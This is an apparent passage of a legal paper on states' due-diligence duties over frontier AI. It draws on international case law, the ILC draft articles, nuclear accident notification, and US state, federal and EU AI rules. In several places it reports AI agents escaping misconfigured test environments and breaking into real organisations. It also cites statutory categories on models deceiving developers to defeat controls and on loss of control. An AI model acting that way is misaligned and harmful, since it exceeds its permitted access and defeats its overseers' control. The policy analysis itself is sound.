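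This matters for frontier models because the outcomes people fear most have never happened. A home state could truthfully say that no model has ever helped anyone cause a pandemic and that any particular model probably never will, but that answer is incomplete under the Commission's definition. The commentary describes ultra-hazardous activities as ones whose danger people rarely expect to materialise but which can do grave harm if it does.

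An affected state would usually have to rely on this definition by analogy, since the articles cover only harm through physical consequences. The analogy seems fair because that limit does not affect how to measure a risk. ITLOS also measured risk by probability and severity.

The Commission did not say how low a "low probability" can be, and the outcome of a dispute about AI could easily depend on the answer. The combined effect must still reach a significant level, so a merely conceivable catastrophe is not enough. The affected state would need evidence that the model had the dangerous capability and a plausible account of how it would lead to harm.

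### What the state was able to do

The leading authority on capacity is the International Court of Justice's 2007 judgment on Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. The Court said a state's duty depends on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit the crime. That capacity depends partly on the state's distance from the events and on its political and other links with those people. It also has legal limits, because a state may act only in ways international law permits.

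The duty arose once a state learned, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The leaders in Belgrade knew about the deep hatred between Bosnian Serbs and Muslims around Srebrenica, and the Court thought the serious risk must have been clear to them, although nobody had proved that they knew of a decision to kill the men there.

On this reasoning, the United States would owe a great deal of care over OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in its territory and subject to its laws. A country connected to a model only through residents who use it would owe much less.

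A home state is likely to argue that its efforts would have been futile because a foreign company would soon have released an equally dangerous model. If the Court's rule that futility is no defence also applies to AI, that argument does not excuse a government that did nothing. It may still spare the government from paying compensation. The Court refused to award Bosnia compensation because nobody had shown with sufficient certainty that Serbia's efforts would have averted the genocide.

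The judgment concerned only the Genocide Convention, and the International Court of Justice expressly declined to lay down a rule for every duty to prevent harm. The judgment is easier to apply to other subjects now that the Court has relied on it for environmental harm in the 2025 climate opinion, including for the link between diligence and a state's capacity to influence events. The rule about futile efforts should also apply outside genocide cases, since it follows from the nature of an obligation of conduct. No court has yet applied this reasoning to AI.

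Limited capacity reduces what a state must do but does not release it from the duty. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that even a state with few resources must do whatever it can, and that a lack of means does not justify undue delay. The International Court of Justice added that the required care increases as a state develops. A rich government that had never hired anyone able to understand a safety evaluation would therefore struggle to use its lack of expertise as an excuse.

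### The standards of the day

A court would also ask what regulators and engineers knew how to do at the time. The International Court of Justice said that states must take account of current standards, which may come from binding or non-binding rules or from recommended technical practices. New knowledge can make the duty stricter. If a readily available technology can deal with a risk, states are expected to use it, although its cost may matter a great deal to a state with limited means.

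For AI, this factor would count most heavily against a government that ignored simple precautions. Engineers have long known how to disconnect a test computer from the internet. After agents had broken into real organisations because a test environment was misconfigured, a home state with no rule on isolating dangerous tests could not easily say that the remedy was unknown or too expensive. It would have a better defence if the danger came from deceptive behaviour that no existing test could reliably detect.

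### A comparison of three systems

A simple way to combine likelihood and gravity is to multiply them, as the table does for three imaginary AI systems. **All the numbers are invented**, and measuring deaths and other losses in dollars is crude.

| System | Chance of a harmful incident abroad in a year | Damage if it happens | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers questions about train times | 1 in 10 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
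| Agent with internet access | 1 in 5 | $50 million | $10 million |
| Model able to help with mass-casualty weapons | 1 in 100,000 | $1 trillion | $10 million |

The calculation shows why a home state should not spend much effort on the chatbot. A court might even find that the chatbot creates no duty, because its combined risk is too small to count as significant. But a thousand such chatbots would cause the same expected damage as the agent. The International Court of Justice said in the climate opinion that states must consider the cumulative effects of activities under their jurisdiction, so a government could not always judge each small system on its own.

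The agent and the weapons model have the same expected damage, but a court would probably require more care over the weapons model. ITLOS gave irreversibility as a reason for its stringent standard. An agent's victims can usually restore their files and claim compensation, but neither remedy helps people killed in an epidemic. The home state would also have more need to act before the weapons model is released, since it could not count on learning from small accidents first.

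The calculation can also mislead about cost. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the expected damage it would have prevented. Suppose safeguards costing $8 million a year would halve the chance of an attack with the weapons model's help, preventing $5 million of expected damage a year. On Hand's test, nobody would have to pay for them. But the International Court of Justice's climate opinion related cost to what a state is capable of. A rich country can afford $8 million, so a court that followed that opinion would probably expect it to require the safeguards. Neither climate opinion explains when a precaution becomes too expensive for a state that could afford it.

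The larger problem is that nobody knows the true probability. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 1,000, the weapons model's expected damage would be $1 billion, a hundred times the figure in the table. A court can ask what a properly informed observer would have thought of the evidence and whether the government responded sensibly, without having to choose between these estimates.

### Whether a government can know the standard in advance

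A government might object that a standard with so many variables gives it no guidance until a court has ruled against it. Judges who know that a disaster happened might also find it more foreseeable than it was. This objection has some force. Cheigh (2024) points out in *Understanding Stringent Due Diligence in the ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* that ITLOS called the standard stringent without making clear what that means.

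In Columbia Law School's *Doing the utmost* (2025), Christina Voigt argues that the courts have shown due diligence to be objective and determinable, and that their detailed list of factors makes it possible to tell lawful conduct from unlawful. A government can use the list to decide what to investigate, but it is less helpful when the factors conflict, for example when a danger is grave but the only effective precaution is very expensive.

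Climate law also has sources of detail that AI law lacks. ITLOS could refer to the Paris Agreement's goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C and to the reports of the UN's climate science panel. The International Court of Justice said that full, good-faith compliance with the climate treaties suggests a state has substantially met its customary duties. No AI treaty offers governments similar reassurance. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of governments supports, summarises the scientific evidence but sets no limit on acceptable risk.

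AI developers have filled part of this gap themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published policies that name dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, and commit the company to stronger safeguards when a model reaches a stated threshold. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies voluntarily committed to set thresholds for severe risks. Companies test new models and describe the results in documents known as system cards. Some national laws now set thresholds too.

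Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 shows that a government could learn of a danger from the developer itself as early as May 2025. Anthropic released the model under stronger safeguards against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold requiring them. It did rule out the need for the next level of safeguards. After Anthropic's warning, American officials could hardly claim that no informed observer had seen the danger. They would have had good reason to ask for the underlying test results and to check that the safeguards worked.

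But a threshold describes what a model can do, and the likelihood of an attack also depends on whether somebody wants to carry it out, has the necessary materials and can get past the safeguards. Anthropic was also acting as a precaution and had not established that the model had reached the threshold. The system card is therefore strong evidence that the home state should have investigated, but much weaker evidence that it should have stopped the release.

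The thresholds are also less useful as a measure of how much care the state owed, because each company writes its own, tests its own models against it and can change it. The International Law Commission expected states to measure themselves against accepted *international* standards, and a single company's policy is not one. The Seoul commitments come closer because many companies made them with governments' encouragement, but they let each company choose its own thresholds. The *Alabama* arbitrators were unwilling to let Britain's domestic habits define due diligence, and a court should be at least as wary of letting an AI company define it. The court could reasonably treat a published safeguard as proof that the precaution was feasible, and then ask why the government had not required other developers of similar models to adopt it.

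Using companies' disclosures as evidence could encourage governments to prefer companies that disclose nothing. The duty to seek information reduces that incentive. Once one developer has shown that models of a certain capability can help with weapons, a properly informed observer would suspect the same of a rival's equally capable model, and the rival's home state would have reason to investigate.

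## What a diligent state must do: authorize, assess, enforce and warn

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) divide the duty of due diligence into a sequence of steps. The state is to require that dangerous activities have its permission, base its decision on a risk assessment, inform the states in danger, supervise the operator, and warn other states if something goes wrong.

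The Commission drafted the articles as a treaty, but governments have never adopted them as one. Pemmaraju, who led the last stage of the work, recalls that the UN General Assembly took note of them. They apply to most AI incidents only by analogy, but they are still the best available list of steps for a diligent state. The International Court of Justice has since confirmed that some of these steps are customary duties where the environment is at risk.

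### A law that requires permission

Under Article 5, states must pass the necessary laws and set up suitable monitoring. Under Article 6, a state must require prior authorization for any activity the articles cover, for any major change to it, and for any plan that would turn a harmless activity into a dangerous one. This requirement also applies to activities that began before the law existed. If an operator breaks the terms of its authorization, the state must respond, if necessary by withdrawing the authorization.

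To apply this to a frontier model, a government first has to decide when a company needs permission. A licence required only before a model's release would not have covered the 2026 tests in which agents broke into real organisations. A better law would also require permission to run an agent with hacking skills anywhere it might reach the internet.

The rule on major changes suits AI well because the same model can become much more dangerous when someone changes its safeguards or tools. British government testers, for example, switched off developers' filters against cyber misuse and gave agents internet access without altering the models themselves. A company that did the same under an Article 6 system would probably need new permission. But developers adjust their models constantly, and a regulator that had to approve every adjustment would have little time for other work. The law would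 have to define which changes require new permission, such as removing a safeguard or giving an agent new tools.

Customary law probably does not require states to license AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, called for frontier AI to be licensed when he spoke at the Council in September 2026. He would have had less need to call for this if states were already required to do it. A government could probably show reasonable care in other ways, such as making developers register dangerous tests and giving officials the power to stop them. Without that power, it would be much harder for a government to show reasonable care.

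### Assessment before the work begins

Under Article 7, a state must base its decision on whether to authorize an activity on an assessment of the harm it could cause in other countries. According to the International Law Commission, the operator may carry out the assessment, but the state should choose a body to evaluate it and accept responsibility for that body's conclusions. A home state could therefore let an AI company test its own model, but would still need to have the results evaluated.

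The leading judgment on assessment concerns the San Juan River, which forms part of the border between Nicaragua and Costa Rica. Each country sued the other over works in the area, and the International Court of Justice decided both cases together on 16 December 2015.

Costa Rica had started building a road near the river in December 2010. The road was to be almost 160 kilometres long, with about 108 kilometres along the river, in an area that included protected wetland. Nicaragua complained that soil from the works was washing into the river. Costa Rica had not carried out an environmental impact assessment. It argued that it faced an emergency, because Nicaragua had sent troops onto disputed land near the river's mouth, and that its own emergency decree exempted the road.

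The Court held that before a state starts an activity, it must find out whether the activity risks significant cross-border harm and, if so, carry out a full assessment. The size and position of Costa Rica's road were enough to require one. The Court saw no emergency that justified going ahead without it, since the road would take years to finish and most of it was far from the disputed land. An exemption in Costa Rican law did not remove the duty. Costa Rica produced studies later, including one about three years into construction, but the Court said these did not meet the duty because an assessment must address future harm.

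Costa Rica had therefore broken international law, even though Nicaragua could not prove that the road had done significant harm. The works had added at most 2 per cent to the river's sediment. The Court's declaration of the breach was Nicaragua's only remedy on this point.

In the other case, Costa Rica argued that Nicaragua should have assessed the effects of its dredging in the river. The Court disagreed, because the dredging did not create a risk of significant harm. It did find that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's sovereignty by digging channels on Costa Rican land.

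The San Juan road judgment went further than some of the Commission's early proposals. According to Pemmaraju, Robert Quentin-Baxter proposed that failing to take a preventive step should not in itself give other states a right of action. Julio Barbosa dropped that proposal but would have allowed redress only if the failure led to harm. Under the judgment, an affected state can obtain a declaration without proving harm, at least where the environment is at risk.

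A home state's assessment of a frontier model would have to examine what the model could do abroad. Testers would need to find out, for example, whether an agent tries to get past a password screen, whether it can break into common hospital software, and whether the test environment is sealed. Tests that began only after release would come too late, as Costa Rica's studies did. Under the reasoning in the dredging case, a government that had checked that a simple chatbot posed no significant risk would not have to assess it in depth.

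A home state might also argue that competition with a rival country left no time for testing. The Court did not decide whether a real emergency could excuse a state, but its treatment of the road suggests that a court would ask what the home state would have lost by waiting a few weeks for the tests.

### Telling other states before the decision

If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, Article 8 requires the state to notify the states likely to suffer it and send them the assessment and the information it is based on. It must then wait up to six months for their answer before deciding whether to authorize the activity. Under Article 9, any of the states involved can ask for consultations about preventive measures. The other states have no veto, so the state may still authorize the activity if the talks fail. It must take their interests into account, however, and they keep their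 legal rights.

The San Juan judgment confirmed part of this as customary law. A state whose assessment reveals a risk of significant cross-border harm must notify and consult the potentially affected state in good faith, where that is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the harm. The Court did not mention a six-month wait. It also did not examine whether Costa Rica should have notified Nicaragua, because Costa Rica had already failed to carry out the assessment.

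These rules are easier to apply to a road than to an AI model. Costa Rica knew which country was across the river, while an AI agent on the internet might damage a server in almost any country. An American regulator could hardly consult every government before each release, and after a six-month wait a model would often no longer be at the frontier. For general risks, a published assessment and a meeting open to interested governments would be a reasonable substitute. Notifying a country individually makes more sense when the danger is specific to it, such as a flaw in the software that controls its electricity grid.

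Most governments, unlike Britain's, have no agreements with the major laboratories that would let them look for dangers themselves. Article 11 would help them a little, because a state that suspects a danger can ask the home state to notify it, giving reasons for the request. If the home state refuses, it must explain why in writing.

### Enforcing the rules

The International Law Commission separates making policy from carrying it out, and a state can fail at either stage. The International Court of Justice made the same point about vigilance in *Pulp Mills*. The tribunal in the *South China Sea* arbitration between the Philippines and China applied it to a state that had a suitable law. China had adopted a wildlife protection law in 1989, but Chinese fishermen were taking endangered giant clams and coral from Scarborough Shoal. In 2016, the tribunal found no evidence that China had enforced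 the law against them, and it held that adopting rules is only one part of due diligence. (China took no part in the case and rejects the award.)

If a home state requires AI companies to isolate the environments where they test their models' hacking skills from the internet, an inspector could check compliance by trying to reach an outside website from inside one. This check would probably have exposed the misconfigured internet access that let Claude models attack real organisations. Officials would also need the power to read test logs, fine companies and suspend tests, as well as colleagues who can interpret the logs.

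An obligation of conduct requires inspectors to follow up a complaint, though not to catch every violation. In a 2015 advisory opinion on illegal fishing off West Africa, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that a flag state must investigate when another state reports one of its vessels, act against the vessel if appropriate, and tell the other state what it has done. A foreign ministry that sent the United States evidence about an American company's AI agent could reasonably expect the same response.

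### Emergency warning and the nuclear model

In an emergency, Article 17 requires a state to notify the states likely to suffer harm "without delay", by the fastest means it has, and to give them all relevant information available. Article 16 requires it to prepare contingency plans beforehand. Outside environmental law, an affected state could base the duty to warn on *Corfu Channel*.

States worked out the details of such a duty after the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986), which the Soviet Union, the United States and China joined.

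The duty to warn of a nuclear accident falls on the state with jurisdiction or control over the reactor or other facility, even if a private company runs it. The duty applies when an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and matter for radiological safety in another state. The state must "forthwith" tell the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It can notify those countries directly or through the IAEA, which also informs other governments.

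The state must then promptly send whatever it knows that would help others protect people, including the likely cause, the make-up of the release, the weather forecast and the protective measures it has taken. It must update this information as events develop and answer requests for more. Every party also names a contact point that other governments can reach at any hour.

The Convention has weaknesses. It sets no deadline in hours for notification and does not say how much radiation is significant. States may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. The Convention also depends on a government's willingness to admit that an accident has happened. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no state reported a release. Scientists later concluded it had most likely come from the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak nuclear plant is located.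 Russia denied that Mayak was the source.

Other countries could measure the ruthenium, but the victim of an AI agent may see only a strange login. The developer may be the only one who knows that an agent was responsible and whether it is still running, so the warning has to start with the developer. Its home state cannot warn others about an incident it does not know about, and therefore needs a law that makes companies report incidents quickly. Australia's experience of OpenAI's late notice shows why governments should not rely on companies' goodwill.

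Suppose an American company's agent leaves a test environment and enters a hospital network in Peru. A notice modeled on those for nuclear accidents would give the time of the break-in, the network addresses the agent used, the accounts it took over and whether the company had stopped the agent. It would also advise the hospital on which passwords to change. The cause could follow later, because the hospital can start protecting its patients without knowing it.

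### What exists for AI

No comparable treaty exists for AI, but the United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements both governments issued after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. Both statements describe the hotline in almost the same words, as a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms the agreement from the Chinese side. Neither government said what an incident is or set a deadline for reporting one.

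In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would each be able to notify the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

| | 1986 nuclear convention | US-China AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who warns | The state with jurisdiction or control over the facility | Each government, about its own country's models |
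| Who receives the warning | The states in danger and the IAEA | The other government |
| What triggers it | A release that may cross a border and affect radiological safety | A "serious" incident, with no announced definition |
| What the warning contains | Time, place, cause, make-up of the release, forecast and protective measures | No announced list |
| When | Immediately, with updates | Promptly, according to Bessent |
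| Point of contact | A named office that other states can reach at any hour | None announced |

Lee (2026), a law professor at Seoul National University, also points out that it is unclear what would trigger a warning and what it would contain, but thinks the hotline could become a foundation for wider emergency arrangements. It would be useful even between two countries. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche's example of AI agents that enter sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. LaRoche thinks it is unclear how one government would then assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A quick call could help if the two governments had already agreed who would answer.

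Trump and Xi met again in China in November. Trump said afterwards that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that no details followed about their content, timing or application. The hotline is useful evidence that both governments think prompt warnings about AI are possible, but weak evidence that they think the law requires such warnings. It also gives third states, such as Australia or Peru, no right to be warned.

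At the Security Council meeting on 23 September, the day before Trump received Xi at the White House, several speakers asked for wider arrangements for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, with secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for international reporting of serious safety incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

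Governments were less united. China's ambassador called for emergency response mechanisms, while the White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. A duty to warn would not need a global regulator. Under the 1986 Convention, states can notify one another directly, and the IAEA has no power to license or close a reactor.

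Altman's request for a way to classify incidents is practical because AI agents misbehave far more often than nuclear accidents occur, and a government warned about every stray action would soon stop reading the warnings. Since 1990, an international scale has ranked nuclear events from 1 to 7. A similar scale for AI could reserve immediate warnings for cases in which an agent had entered another country's systems without permission or was still out of control.

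### Trade secrets and security

Companies and governments have reasons to dislike these duties. An assessment of a frontier model may reveal how the developer trained it. A warning about an intrusion may describe an unpatched software flaw, which a rival government could exploit before the software's owner fixes it. The United States might also be reluctant to tell China how well an American model can break into computers.

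Article 14 allows the state to withhold information that is vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. The state must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as it can in the circumstances. The International Law Commission describes this as a narrow exception to the duties to share information under Articles 8, 12 (exchanges while the activity continues) and 13 (information for the public). It did not list Article 17's emergency warnings among those duties.

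This is a good answer for most AI incidents. The hospital in Peru needs to know which accounts the agent took over, but it doesn't need the model's training data or design, so the home state could leave those out and still send a useful warning. The home state could also follow a rule from the 1986 Convention that lets a state provide information in confidence and so restrict how others use it.

The affected state has more trouble checking whether the other government has withheld too much. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain refused to produce naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion against Britain from the refusal. Article 19 of the Commission's articles offers a partial remedy. If the two states have not agreed within six months on how to settle their dispute, either can demand an impartial fact-finding commission. That might help in a dispute over an old assessment,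 but it is far too slow for an attack in progress.

The hardest case is an unrepaired flaw in software that both countries use. If an American AI agent found one and used it to enter a Chinese power company's network, the United States could withhold the method and tell China which machines to disconnect. But a skilled engineer might work out the flaw from that advice. Article 14 has no rule for weighing that danger against the danger to the power supply. Complete silence would still be hard to call good faith, since the United States could at least tell China that an intrusion was under way and that the US government had not ordered it.

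## How the rules of the main home states measure up

Most frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are based in the United States. The leading Chinese developers include Alibaba and DeepSeek, and Europe's best-known developer, Mistral, is French. As of December 2026, laws in all these places require some developers to assess their models and report some accidents. China comes closest to requiring developers to get permission first. None of these AI laws requires officials to warn a government on another continent that an agent has entered its systems.

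### Three American states

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, so its binding rules come from individual states. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

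A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards and protects unreleased model weights. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Normally every three months, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

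California leaves the content of these safeguards to the developer. No official approves the framework, and the act sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. A company could therefore comply by writing a weak framework and following it.

The framework has to address catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing an attack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. The victims need not be Californians, so a developer also has to consider harm abroad, such as an epidemic in Peru.

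The reporting duty is much narrower than it first appears. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which must fall into one of four categories:

- interference with or theft of model weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its own developer to defeat the developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it

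A developer would probably have nothing to report under SB 53 if its agent copied every patient record in a Peruvian hospital but injured nobody. The same is true of the break-ins that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026, which involved unauthorised access and compromised accounts. A foreign government would most want to hear about incidents like these.

New York and Illinois copied California's definitions but added some stricter duties. The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July.

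| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
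| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Statement filed before operating | None | Renewed at least every two years | Renewed at least every year |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three states also have a 24-hour deadline when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois are an improvement, but they do not apply to a break-in that falls outside the definition. New York's new office can fill some of this gap because it may consider additional reporting requirements.

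From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, its owners and three people officials can contact. Neither act provides for officials to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous, so the requirement looks only a little like a licence.

Illinois has gone furthest in checking developers' compliance. DLA Piper (2026) describes the state's act as the only AI law in the United States that requires third-party audits. The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and can see unredacted documents. But the audit tests whether the company has complied with the act and its own framework, so passing it would not show that the framework was adequate. The developer can also redact the copy of the report it sends to officials.

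These acts matter beyond the states that passed them because a developer cannot easily run different safety programmes in different states. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states account for about 40 per cent of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the acts have in practice created a national compliance standard.

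It is too early to know how well anyone will enforce that standard. California's act was the only one in force in 2026. In February, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, said it was too soon to judge its effect, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The same month, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards the company had promised in its own framework. OpenAI denied breaking the law. Incident reports are confidential, and California will not publish its first anonymized summary of them until 2027.

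A single $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. A prosecutor could allege several violations, and bad publicity might cost far more, but a major developer would hardly delay a release just to avoid a $1 million penalty.

### The federal government's voluntary arrangements

Federal officials mostly rely on developers' agreement. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models with the consent of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call in June 2026 that President Trump had just signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, interpreted the order as a turn towards oversight, at least on national security.

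The main promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. (Trump has told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The executives were from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign.

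Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator should check them again, and an independent board committee should oversee the process.

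These are sensible controls, and the promise about hacking addresses the right problem. But the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to test.

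General criminal law does not fill the gap. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally enter computers without authorization, but when an AI agent leaves its test environment and enters other computers, prosecutors may be unable to find a person who intended the intrusion.

### Attempts to override state laws

While it was seeking these promises, the Trump administration was also trying to limit the states' binding rules. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also bars states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and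 other states of AI regulation* (2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement arguing that federal rules already override some state laws.

None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that the president and the commission have no power to displace state law on their own. The pressure may still have an effect. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

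Congress could override state laws, and the leading bill would do so in part. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, started with a June draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In July they introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

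The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports and license outside auditors, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Those auditors would assess the largest developers on a continuing basis. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, adds that the Secretary of Commerce could order a company to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. None of the three state acts includes such a power. In return, states could not impose new duties on developers over risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting.

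Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only less strict state laws and to require more incident reporting. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. Pending bills lapse when the present Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to introduce theirs again.

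Industry groups want one national standard. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told a panel in December that conflicting state rules would be especially costly for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, answered that states had acted because Congress had not, and that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

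A good federal law would be better for an affected state abroad than three US state laws, because it would provide a single office to contact, and that office could stop a dangerous model. Overriding state law is therefore not careless in itself, but it would become hard to defend if the federal government replaced the states' rules with only voluntary promises.

### Why a federal state cannot blame its constitution

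The United States could not defend a claim over a company's AI agent by arguing that Congress had refused to legislate, or that a US state such as California controlled the matter. Article 3 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility prevents a state from using its own law to show that it committed no wrong. Under Article 32, a responsible state also cannot rely on its internal law to justify failing to end the breach or make reparation.

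The Commission's commentary on Article 32 uses a Californian example. In 1906, Japan protested to the United States about discrimination against Japanese children in California's schools. Japan dealt with the federal government, and the dispute ended when California changed its rules.

A state is responsible for breaching an international obligation even if its government lacked the domestic power to comply. In 2004, in *Avena*, the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review the convictions and sentences of 51 Mexicans because American police had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. In 2008, the US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* that neither the judgment nor the president's instruction bound the Texas courts. Texas executed José Medellín that August, a few weeks after the International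 Court had ordered a stay. In 2009, the International Court held that the United States had breached that order, although the federal government had tried to comply.

The same principle lets the United States take credit for state regulation such as SB 53, because California's legislature and emergency office are organs of the United States under Article 4. But the Justice Department is also a US organ, so if its task force persuaded a court to strike down a reporting rule and nobody replaced it, an affected foreign state could cite the lawsuit as evidence of carelessness.

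France would have a different version of the problem because European Union law gives the European Commission, the Union's executive, the power to supervise general-purpose models. French officials therefore cannot regulate Mistral's models as they please. But Peru never agreed to that arrangement, and a treaty among European governments cannot take away Peru's rights against France.

### The European Union

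The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most complete binding rules. It applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based, so it covers OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Mistral. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can add other models because of their capabilities or reach. The Act sets no revenue threshold.

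A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce systemic risks and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then.

The developer must report a serious incident "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

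A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets more precise reporting deadlines. Developers that follow it make a first report within two days if a model is involved in such a disruption, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include a cyberattack. The breach category would cover many break-ins that California's definition leaves out. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these deadlines.

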